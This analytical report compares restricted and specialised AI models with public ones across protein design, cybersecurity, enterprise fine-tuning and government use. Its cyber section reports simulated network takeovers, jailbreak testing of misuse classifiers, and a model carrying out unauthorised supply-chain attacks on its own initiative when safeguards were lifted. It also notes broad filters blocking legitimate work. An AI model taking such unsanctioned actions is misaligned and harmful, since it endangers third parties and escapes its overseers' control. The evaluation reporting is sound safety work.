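OpenAI has now made part of the comparison it omitted for GPT-4b micro, though with a different model. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that an internal general-purpose model matched or beat specialised protein models on many design tasks. The model used only reasoning and code it wrote, without calling the specialised models. The tests included designing small proteins to attach to a target and ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability. The model was still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures.

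GPT-6.2, the non-public model, is general-purpose, while its rivals are specialised. OpenAI's main argument for using it is flexibility. A specialised model accepts only certain kinds of input, and changing them can require new software or more training. With GPT-6.2, researchers could ask how a molecule fits a protein, add the position of a known bond, and ask again in the same way.

The internal model's results come from computer tests, whose limits OpenAI had acknowledged when it built GPT-4b micro. The laboratory evidence is for GPT-6.2. In tests with a partner, Onava, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. Specialised models had helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so OpenAI can't credit the binding to GPT-6.2 alone. A GPT-6.2 model, Astra, was released to the public on 17 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release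 Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have also found that general models can work directly with protein sequences. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), they asked several frontier models to identify functional regions, spot the loss of essential amino acids and predict what the proteins do. The researchers found the results intriguing but had not tested the models against specialised methods. The study therefore supports OpenAI's claim that general models have learned some protein biology, but doesn't show that they outperform those methods.

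### Isomorphic Labs and AlphaFold 3

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Google's parent Alphabet created out of DeepMind, has compared its private drug design engine directly with AlphaFold 3, which outsiders can use. AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic developed with Google DeepMind and announced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. Google DeepMind offers a server for it, but only for non-commercial research, as Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold* notes. Isomorphic keeps the newer engine for its own projects and those of its partners.

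In a February 2026 technical report, Isomorphic claimed that the engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules sit in proteins, on cases chosen to be unlike the training data. Such cases matter because a new drug target is often unlike anything researchers have studied. If the result is right, the engine's advantage over a public model is much larger than any OpenAI has shown for Rosalind.

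The comparison has weaknesses. AlphaFold 3 was almost two years old by then, so some of the difference reflects ordinary progress, and the gap would probably be smaller against the best newer public model. "Twice as accurate" could also mean a rise from 10% of cases to 20% or from 45% to 90%, which would have very different value to a chemist. Isomorphic ran the test itself and hasn't released the engine, so outsiders can run AlphaFold 3 on the same molecules but can't check the engine's results. Knowing how a molecule sits in a protein is only an early step towards a drug, which must also be absorbed, last long enough in the body and be safe.

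Drug companies can't use the AlphaFold server for commercial work, so their public alternative is the best model with a commercial licence. For them, the gap between restricted and public models may be wider than the accuracy figures show.

### The size of the gap

OpenAI's specialised models have outscored its own public models by 1 to 7 percentage points. Only the 7-point difference, in help with laboratory protocols, looks likely to be more than noise. The arrival of GPT-6 Astra then changed scores in medicinal chemistry and genomics by about 20 points. Isomorphic's doubling of AlphaFold 3's accuracy is the best candidate for a large gap, but it comes from the company's own test against an older model. GPT-4b micro may have been well ahead of public protein models, or level with them, when Retro used it. Its fifty-fold figure doesn't show which, because the experiment didn't include a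 public model.

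## Cybersecurity models with and without safeguards

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as the public GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. Anthropic had already released two versions of one model in this way in June 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 to approved defenders and Claude Fable 5 to everyone else.

### Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It released the model only to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The best outside measure of the ability that led Anthropic to restrict the model comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

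*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on short expert-level tasks that each test one skill. No model could complete tasks of that difficulty before April 2025. AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

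Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, the public Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Both could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and it is rare for a restricted and a public model to be compared with the same resources.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds its results and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

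| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower, a second range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (public) | 0 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 (public) | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because with ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because no model had finished that range before.

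The two checkpoints also help explain why people disagreed about Mythos Preview. According to the research group Epoch AI, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while Glasswing partners received the stronger version. Someone who relied on the first AISI result could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was withholding little capability that the public didn't already have.

AISI's short tasks no longer distinguished the models well, so the advantage of Mythos Preview, the restricted model, was visible only in longer attacks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of the short tasks every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

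Even the longer attacks took place on small, weakly protected networks that nobody was defending, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack networks of that kind once it had been given access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against good defences.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release this level of ability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and Fable 5 was the result. Its main safeguards are misuse classifiers. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to distil the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told of the switch.

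Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Fable and Mythos both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards*, Anthropic describes the containment layer as a configuration that it applies while the model runs, separate from the weights.

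How far Fable falls short of Mythos depends on the request. Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no switch to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos. But Fable made no progress on offensive cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests. For those tests, Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests instead of passing them to Opus, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The result therefore shows only that the classifiers worked on straightforward requests.

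Anthropic's system card, which the launch announcement summarises, reports that Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, showed little misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or going along with misuse. The level was about the same as in Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expects the same of Fable because the underlying model is the same. But Anthropic also says that models of this class could give malicious users substantial help that they couldn't get elsewhere. A model that shows little misaligned behaviour can therefore still be dangerous to offer without filters.

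Using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein language models, although they had not been trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic routes most of Fable's biology and chemistry requests to Opus, including many harmless ones.

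Before launch, Anthropic tested the classifiers mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Outsiders competing for rewards found none in more than 1,000 hours, and neither did the specialist firms that Anthropic hired to try long tasks. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief first period of testing. In another partner's tests, Fable complied with no harmful single-message requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

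These are good results for a new system, but most come from Anthropic's own account, and AISI's progress suggests that a skilled team with more time might have succeeded. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. To help with this, it keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

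### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put more of Astra's safeguards into the model itself. It trains Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, runs classifiers around the model, and looks for abuse afterwards. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company has also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as high risk. The same weights can therefore refuse a request from one account and accept it from another.

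At launch, OpenAI planned to allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of testers, and then for approved defenders through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI notes that its published test results reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". This wording suggests one model with different permissions, although OpenAI doesn't state that the weights are identical. GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, received extra training.

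Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show how often an attacker would get useful help, because a determined user can try more than once. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, ten attempts would produce at least one success 59% of the time. However, OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring may stop someone who keeps trying.

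Evidence about the abilities those safeguards block is mixed. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In a separate evaluation, the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It did exploit a common browser, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that the test setup had one of the browser's usual protections switched off. Irregular's results support a sharp rise in ability but don't confirm everything OpenAI found.

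AISI has since tested Astra without its cyber safeguards on a harder range. The range is a simulated company with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route to a takeover, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI spent five months on it and expected no public model to finish it in 2026.

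| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, which some news reports gave as the time it needed. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, a few days before the public release. Unless OpenAI changed the model considerably before releasing it, the model the public is now using can take over this network for less than $200, though its safeguards are meant to stop users from getting it to do so.

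The test was easier than an attack on a real company. It had no security team, AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection, and the software lacked the latest patches, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. However, AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding it could improve the results.

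AISI has published no Zero Energy result for any Claude model, so this evidence does not support ranking OpenAI's public models above Anthropic's restricted one. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models later. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* nevertheless ranks OpenAI's models higher, describing the two Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. Sol's failure on the Zero Energy range shows how much OpenAI's own models have improved, but a comparison with Anthropic's would require Mythos 5 to attempt it too.

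### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

Google's first restricted model in this line was a specialised version of the public Gemini 3.5 Flash, finetuned to find, confirm and repair software flaws. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that the cyber model found 55 confirmed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, while the ordinary model found 47 in the same number of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The cyber model's 17% advantage over its base is modest and probably reflects greater skill rather than fewer refusals, since Google says it ran these tests without safety guardrails.

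Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, is harder to classify because Google doesn't say whether it has the same weights as the public Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that both versions have "the same foundational intelligence" and that rigorous cybersecurity training helped to improve their shared core. The public version has safeguards against offensive cyber use, and Google says it restricts the cyber version to trusted defenders because its safeguards are looser. This fits either a single model with two sets of permissions or two models that Google finetuned separately at the end of training.

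The published scores don't show whether extra training contributes anything to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber's performance. The model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in existing software, ahead of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, SC Media reports. Google also says its Chrome team got 2.6 times as many correct repairs from the model as from the best commercial models. Neither comparison includes the ordinary 3.8 Flash. Google could measure the effect of the extra training by running both versions on CyberGym with the same looser safeguards.

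Google distributes the cyber version through the Fairwind Program, mainly to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google checks each organisation's background, allows only its security teams to use the model, and requires the organisation to track what they do. These conditions replace some of the safeguards that Google has loosened in the model.

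The restricted versions from the three companies therefore differ from the public ones in different ways:

| Public version | Restricted version | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Safeguards only, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue access | Apparently permissions only |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | Extra training and permissions |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Extra training and access |
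| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Safeguards, and possibly extra training |

### A gap that a developer can close overnight

Anthropic could give Fable's users the abilities of Mythos without any new training by turning off a classifier, and could reverse this the next day. It showed that it can also restrict access quickly when it suspended access to both models after the June launch, which it later restored. Refusals trained into a model take longer to change, unless the developer has also made them adjustable, as OpenAI did with Astra.

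This flexibility lets a developer start with filters that are too broad and narrow them as it learns which requests are harmless. Meanwhile, the broad filters hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow or stop defensive security work, and even long tasks unrelated to security.

Outsiders can also gain restricted abilities without the developer's consent. To misuse a model that exists only inside a company, an outsider has to steal its weights or get into the company's systems. Fable and Astra already take requests from the public, so an attacker needs only to find a weakness in their safeguards. If someone published a universal jailbreak, many users could gain the restricted abilities at once and keep them until the developer noticed and fixed the fault. A vetted version is less at risk because fewer people can access it, but it also has fewer filters to stop a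 customer who turns out to be malicious.

Safeguards against misuse also do little to stop a model from attacking on its own initiative. In September, AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI designed the classifiers to block such activity too, but they can do so only where OpenAI runs them. A developer that lifts them for trusted customers or its own staff has to rely more on the model's training and on other monitoring.

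## Custom enterprise models against newer general models

A specialised model keeps its lead only while the benefit of its extra training exceeds the progress general models have made since. GPT-Rosalind's margins over GPT-5.5 were small compared with the gains from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already seen the same pattern in programming. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a model specialised for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), with o3, a later general reasoning model.

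To prepare for the 2024 IOI, a programming contest for school pupils, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its general model o1, focusing on hard programming problems. It then added a hand-designed procedure for selecting which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and the procedure grouped those that gave the same outputs on 256 test inputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the contest limit.

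OpenAI gave o3 no such procedure. During its reinforcement learning, o3 developed its own way of checking its work, which was to write a slow, simple program and compare the answers with those of a faster one. OpenAI tested the models in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competition site that rates programmers:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
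| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training raised o1's rating by 134 points, and the selection procedure added another 407. The step from o1 to o3 was worth 1,051 points, nearly twice as much as both together. The usual Elo formula for such ratings turns o3's 510-point lead into a probability:

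P(o3 finishes ahead of o1-ioi) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−510/400)) ≈ 0.95

In the live olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the field. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi passed that threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. o3 made about 1,000 attempts at each problem, so its higher score didn't come from making more attempts, though each attempt may have used more computing power.

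The comparison is limited because OpenAI used far more computing power to train o3 than o1, and the version of o3 tested on the olympiad problems was newer than the one in the table. OpenAI also never gave o3 the olympiad training, so although the newer general model beat the older specialist, a specialised o3 might have beaten both.

### What a client can buy

A business that wants a model suited to its own work has four main options, and three of them change the model itself:

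| Option | What the client supplies | Changes the weights? | When a better general model appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples with correct answers | Yes | Train again on the new model |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Tasks and a way to score answers | Yes | Train again, reusing the tasks and scoring |
| Joint training with the developer | A large private dataset, and often staff | Yes, sometimes from an early stage | Repeat a long project |
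| General model with tools and private data | Documents, databases and software | No | Switch models and retest |

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the client defines the scoring program, called a grader, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. OpenAI aimed the service at fields such as law, finance and security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. A law firm, for example, could reward a model for citing the right clause of a contract. The method suits work where a client can more easily recognise a good answer than write thousands of them.

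OpenAI and Retro trained GPT-4b micro together. Amazon sells a similar arrangement as a standard product called Nova Forge, in which clients start from a partly trained version of Amazon's Nova model and mix their own data with Amazon's (AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025)). Amazon argues that customising a finished proprietary model changes it only superficially. If clients train an open-weight model further, they lack the original data, and the model may lose general skills such as following instructions. Amazon has an interest in this argument, because it charges $100,000 a year for Nova Forge, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*. Early customers included Sony, Reddit and Nomura Research Institute (Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025)).

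The fourth option does not change the model's weights. Software searches the client's documents for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt, or lets the model query a database. The private information stays outside the model, so the client can use it with a better model as soon as one appears.

OpenAI is withdrawing from the first two options. It has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, and existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum. Models that clients have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the general models they are based on. The software company Tessl attributes the decision to better general models, which reduce the need for fine-tuning. The forum poster's guess that OpenAI wants to save money is also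 plausible.

Many customers still rely on tuned versions of old models. In February 2026 Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for current customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of them had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models. By then GPT-4o was several generations behind OpenAI's best general model. Heavy use doesn't prove that the tuned versions were better, since replacing a working system also costs money.

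### BloombergGPT and financial reasoning

The financial data company Bloomberg trained its own model from scratch in 2023. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes the model, which has 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens. Bloomberg compared it with three openly available models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, and used published scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 because it lacked access to that model.

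BloombergGPT was far ahead of the open models at judging the sentiment of financial text. It also led by a large margin at finding names and linking them to the right entities, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025). BLOOM, which was 3.5 times as large, was slightly better at finding names alone. Bloomberg's choice of tests favoured its model's strength in sentiment analysis. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) counts 7 sentiment tasks among the 17 financial ones.

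OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month as Bloomberg's paper. On ConvFinQA, a test of questions about company reports, BloombergGPT answered 43% correctly, and GPT-4 scored between 69% and 76% without any worked examples. Untrained people scored 47%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) collects these figures from earlier studies, so the prompts may have differed, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of at least 26 points.

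ConvFinQA questions come with the relevant part of the report, so training on Bloomberg's archives gives a model little advantage. The model has to pick out the right numbers and do several steps of arithmetic. The evidence suggests that general models are better at this kind of financial work, and they had already outperformed BloombergGPT before most people heard of it.

### Fixed labels and unpublished experiments

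Small specialised models do much better on tasks with narrow rules. In relation extraction, for example, a model reads a passage and records relationships such as who works for which company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) measured performance on this task with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false relationships. A tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.844 over seven datasets, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

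Only the tuned model had worked examples in its prompts, two in each. When the researchers tested a version without examples, it still scored 0.821 and led on all seven datasets, so most of the advantage came from training. Each dataset has its own conventions about what counts as a relationship, and a general model that sees only the list of labels has to guess at them, however well it reasons.

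*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) found a similar pattern when models sorted sensitive documents into 51 subcategories. A tuned model running on local hardware beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main benchmark. GPT-5 lost points partly because it used subcategories that weren't on the list. Tuning improved adherence to the list by 29.2 points but the choice of broad category by only 8.7, so the model had mostly learned the client's classification scheme.

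Such a lead may be easier to close than it looks. Software can force a general model to choose from a list of permitted labels, which would prevent invented labels without any training. The tuned model's lead also fell to 7.4 points on real data. A client should try a strict output format and a few dozen examples before paying for a custom model.

Whether a tuned model beats a general one can also depend on which general model the researcher picks. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, higher than GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but lower than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846).

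*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a harder test, because its questions require reasoning as well as specialised knowledge of materials science. It contains 330 multiple-choice problems drawn from academic and industrial research, some of it unpublished. Each problem describes a real study and asks what the researchers found or what the evidence supports. The team trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on materials science and raised its score from 36.7% to 55.4%.

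GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, scored 53.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 58.4%. The specialist scored 1.7 points higher, which is within that interval, so the two are tied. The result is still impressive for a model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, because it trailed Astra by 17 points before its specialised training.

The errors suggest why domain data helped. In 83% of wrong answers to multiple-answer problems, models included an outcome that the study had not reported. General reasoning can produce a plausible prediction, but experiments often turn out differently, and a model trained on more text about similar materials has a better chance of predicting when they will.

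There are two reasons for caution. The same team built the benchmark and the specialised model, and used the benchmark to guide training. The models also worked without tools or documents, whereas a company could let Astra search its laboratory records. Materials science is the best case here for specialisation against a current frontier model, but comparing the specialist to Astra with access to the client's own data would matter most to a client.

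### Medicine and law

*MedMeta* (2026) compared how well Google's general model Gemma and MedGemma, a version trained further on medicine, wrote the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. When the models relied only on their training, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher (p = 0.004). Neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference when the models were given the source studies.

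Medical training can even make a model worse at handling medical jargon. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medically tuned model with 8 billion parameters, with its general counterpart from the Llama 3.1 family. UltraMedical did worse on both jargon tests and was more overconfident about specialised terms. The researchers found that the tuning overweighted parts of the model that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge.

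Both studies compare a small specialist with a general model of the same family. A specialist that barely beats the model it was trained from will probably lose to the next generation of general models. The evidence in medicine therefore favours a strong general model with good access to documents. Training on a hospital's private records might add more, but neither study used them. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models do better in everyday clinical practice.

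The evidence on law is thinner. *Xpertbench* (2026) includes expert tasks in law and finance but covers only general models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall with 66.2%, but no model was best in every field. In science and engineering, GPT-5.2 scored 46.1%, slightly below the older GPT-5 at 48.2%. That difference may be noise, but it is a reason for a law firm to run its own tests before replacing a custom model with a newer general one. The comparisons in other fields suggest that a tuned model could do well at sorting contracts into a firm's own categories, and that a general model would be better at judging how an unusual clause affects a deal.

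### Government versions

Most government products are ordinary models on approved computers. ChatGPT Gov offers the public model's capabilities in secure clouds, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Gov for federal agency use* (2025), and agencies can run it in their own Microsoft cloud. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* reports that Claude for Government provides much the same tools as the commercial product in an environment that meets a high federal security standard. In September 2026, the newest model on Claude for Government was Fable 5.1, which the public could also use.

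Some agencies can get restricted models too. On 30 November Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud to security teams that pass its checks, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). These teams get cyber abilities that Anthropic keeps from the public, but it doesn't describe the model as a special government version.

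According to Anthropic, Claude Gov is different because the company changed the model. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* claims that the models better understand intelligence and defence documents, are more proficient in important languages and dialects, and analyse cybersecurity data better, but it gives no test scores. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit against the Department of War, refers to a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". It also says Claude Gov is less likely to refuse work with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

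The differences in permissions are much better documented, because neither side disputed them in court. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records three:

- Software on the commercial Claude can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.
- As of January 2026, the department's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.
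- The policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

Permissions can affect how capable a model seems to a customer. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A model that stopped refusing could easily have seemed more capable to the agency's staff.

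Claude Gov may well be better than the commercial Claude at a few narrow tasks, since fine-tuning on unusual material often helps. But the public evidence shows only that it refuses less, operates under looser rules and runs on classified networks. Anthropic could test whether it is more capable by giving both models unclassified documents in the relevant languages and scoring refusals separately from errors. OpenAI also offers custom national-security models "on a limited basis", and its announcement doesn't compare them with its public models either.

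### Paying for a short lead

A custom model with a small advantage can be worth buying if the client uses it often enough. Suppose a bank sorts 10 million documents a year and a custom model is 1 percentage point more accurate than a general one. The bank avoids 100,000 errors, and if each costs $1 to correct, the saving covers the price of Nova Forge for a year, not counting computing and staff. If a general model catches up after six months, the saving halves and the bank loses money. If each error costs $10 to correct, the bank saves $500,000 in those six months.

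Clients may choose a custom model mainly for its cost, privacy and stability rather than its accuracy. A small model that only matches a frontier model's accuracy can be cheaper to run, and a client can keep it on its own hardware so that sensitive documents stay in-house. A tuned model also stays the same until the client changes it, which is useful to a bank or hospital that has to test every new version before use.

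The client's data and graders can remain useful after the model is superseded. A client that owns a good set of test cases can measure each new general model on the day of release, then switch to it or use the same material to train it. In January, OpenAI's customers will lose the training option unless they move to another supplier or an open-weight model.

Timing is harder to plan for, because a custom model's lead may be shorter than the client thinks. A developer may already be using the general model that will overtake it, months before releasing that model to the public. OpenAI promises government customers "insight into what's coming next". A business without that information could sign a one-year contract for a custom model whose replacement is already finished.

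## How far and how long public models lag

A client deciding whether to pay for a custom model would like to know how many months public models lag behind the developer's best one, and how much models improve in that time. Developers rarely publish either number, so outsiders have to estimate the lag from announcement dates, then use general trends in AI progress to estimate the difference in ability.

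### What announcements leave out

Outsiders usually learn about an internal model when its developer announces an impressive result from it. Staff were already using the model by then, so a lag counted from the announcement is too short. For example, OpenAI's agents had started on the Millennium problems a week before the company announced its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI gave no starting date for the ten results of 1 August, but the work must have begun some time earlier, because people had already turned the arguments into manuscripts and the model had translated each one into Lean.

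Developers have little reason to publicise an internal model that is barely better than their product, so the known cases probably overstate the typical difference in ability. A list of completed releases may also understate the typical wait for public release, because it leaves out models that have not yet been released.

Some models are never released. *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, discusses the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, which customers expected in late 2024. They may have missed little. Bloomberg reported at the time that the model beat its predecessor, but by less than it should have given its size and cost, though the research firm SemiAnalysis said it had performed well.

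The same essay, from early 2025, suggested that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use, though its author called this pure speculation. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, which fits both the theory and the simpler explanation that the model wasn't finished when the essay appeared.

Computing power makes announced results even harder to interpret. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to Correio Braziliense's *OpenAI mobiliza milhares de agentes de IA para solucionar problema matemático* (2026). A customer using the same model on an ordinary subscription won't get the same results. OpenAI's October results, which were cheaper to produce, are a better guide to what that customer might get.

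### Five dated cases

The table shows the number of days between the first public announcement of a model or its results and the first release of that model or its successor.

| Model | Announced | Released | Days | Was the released version as strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Deep Think, Olympiad version | July 2025 | 1 August 2025, in a faster version | Under 31 | No: bronze level instead of gold |
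| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 | Not with GPT-5 in August 2025; later date unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 63 | Roughly, except in fields where filters apply |
| Internal version of GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, to selected customers | 33 | Not shown |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | 8 September 2026 | No confirmed release by 24 November | Over 77 | Not applicable |

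Each number depends on when counting starts and stops. Mythos has an earlier possible start date because Anthropic accidentally left draft announcements on a public server in late March 2026. In one of them, the company said it had finished training the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that Anthropic then confirmed it was already testing the model with selected customers. The lag is 74 days counting from 27 March, and between 101 and 128 days counting from February, when Amodei says Anthropic began holding the model back.

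The end date is also uncertain, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable soon after launch. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalled that it had been up for "the day or so". The essay, written in late June, described the strongest models as unavailable to the public at any price. Most people therefore got lasting access to a model of this class at least eleven weeks after the April announcement.

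In cybersecurity, however, a public model caught up with the first version of Mythos Preview sooner. GPT-5.5 had matched it on AISI's simulated network by May, so the release lag for that one ability lasted weeks, although Glasswing partners had a stronger version of Mythos Preview by then.

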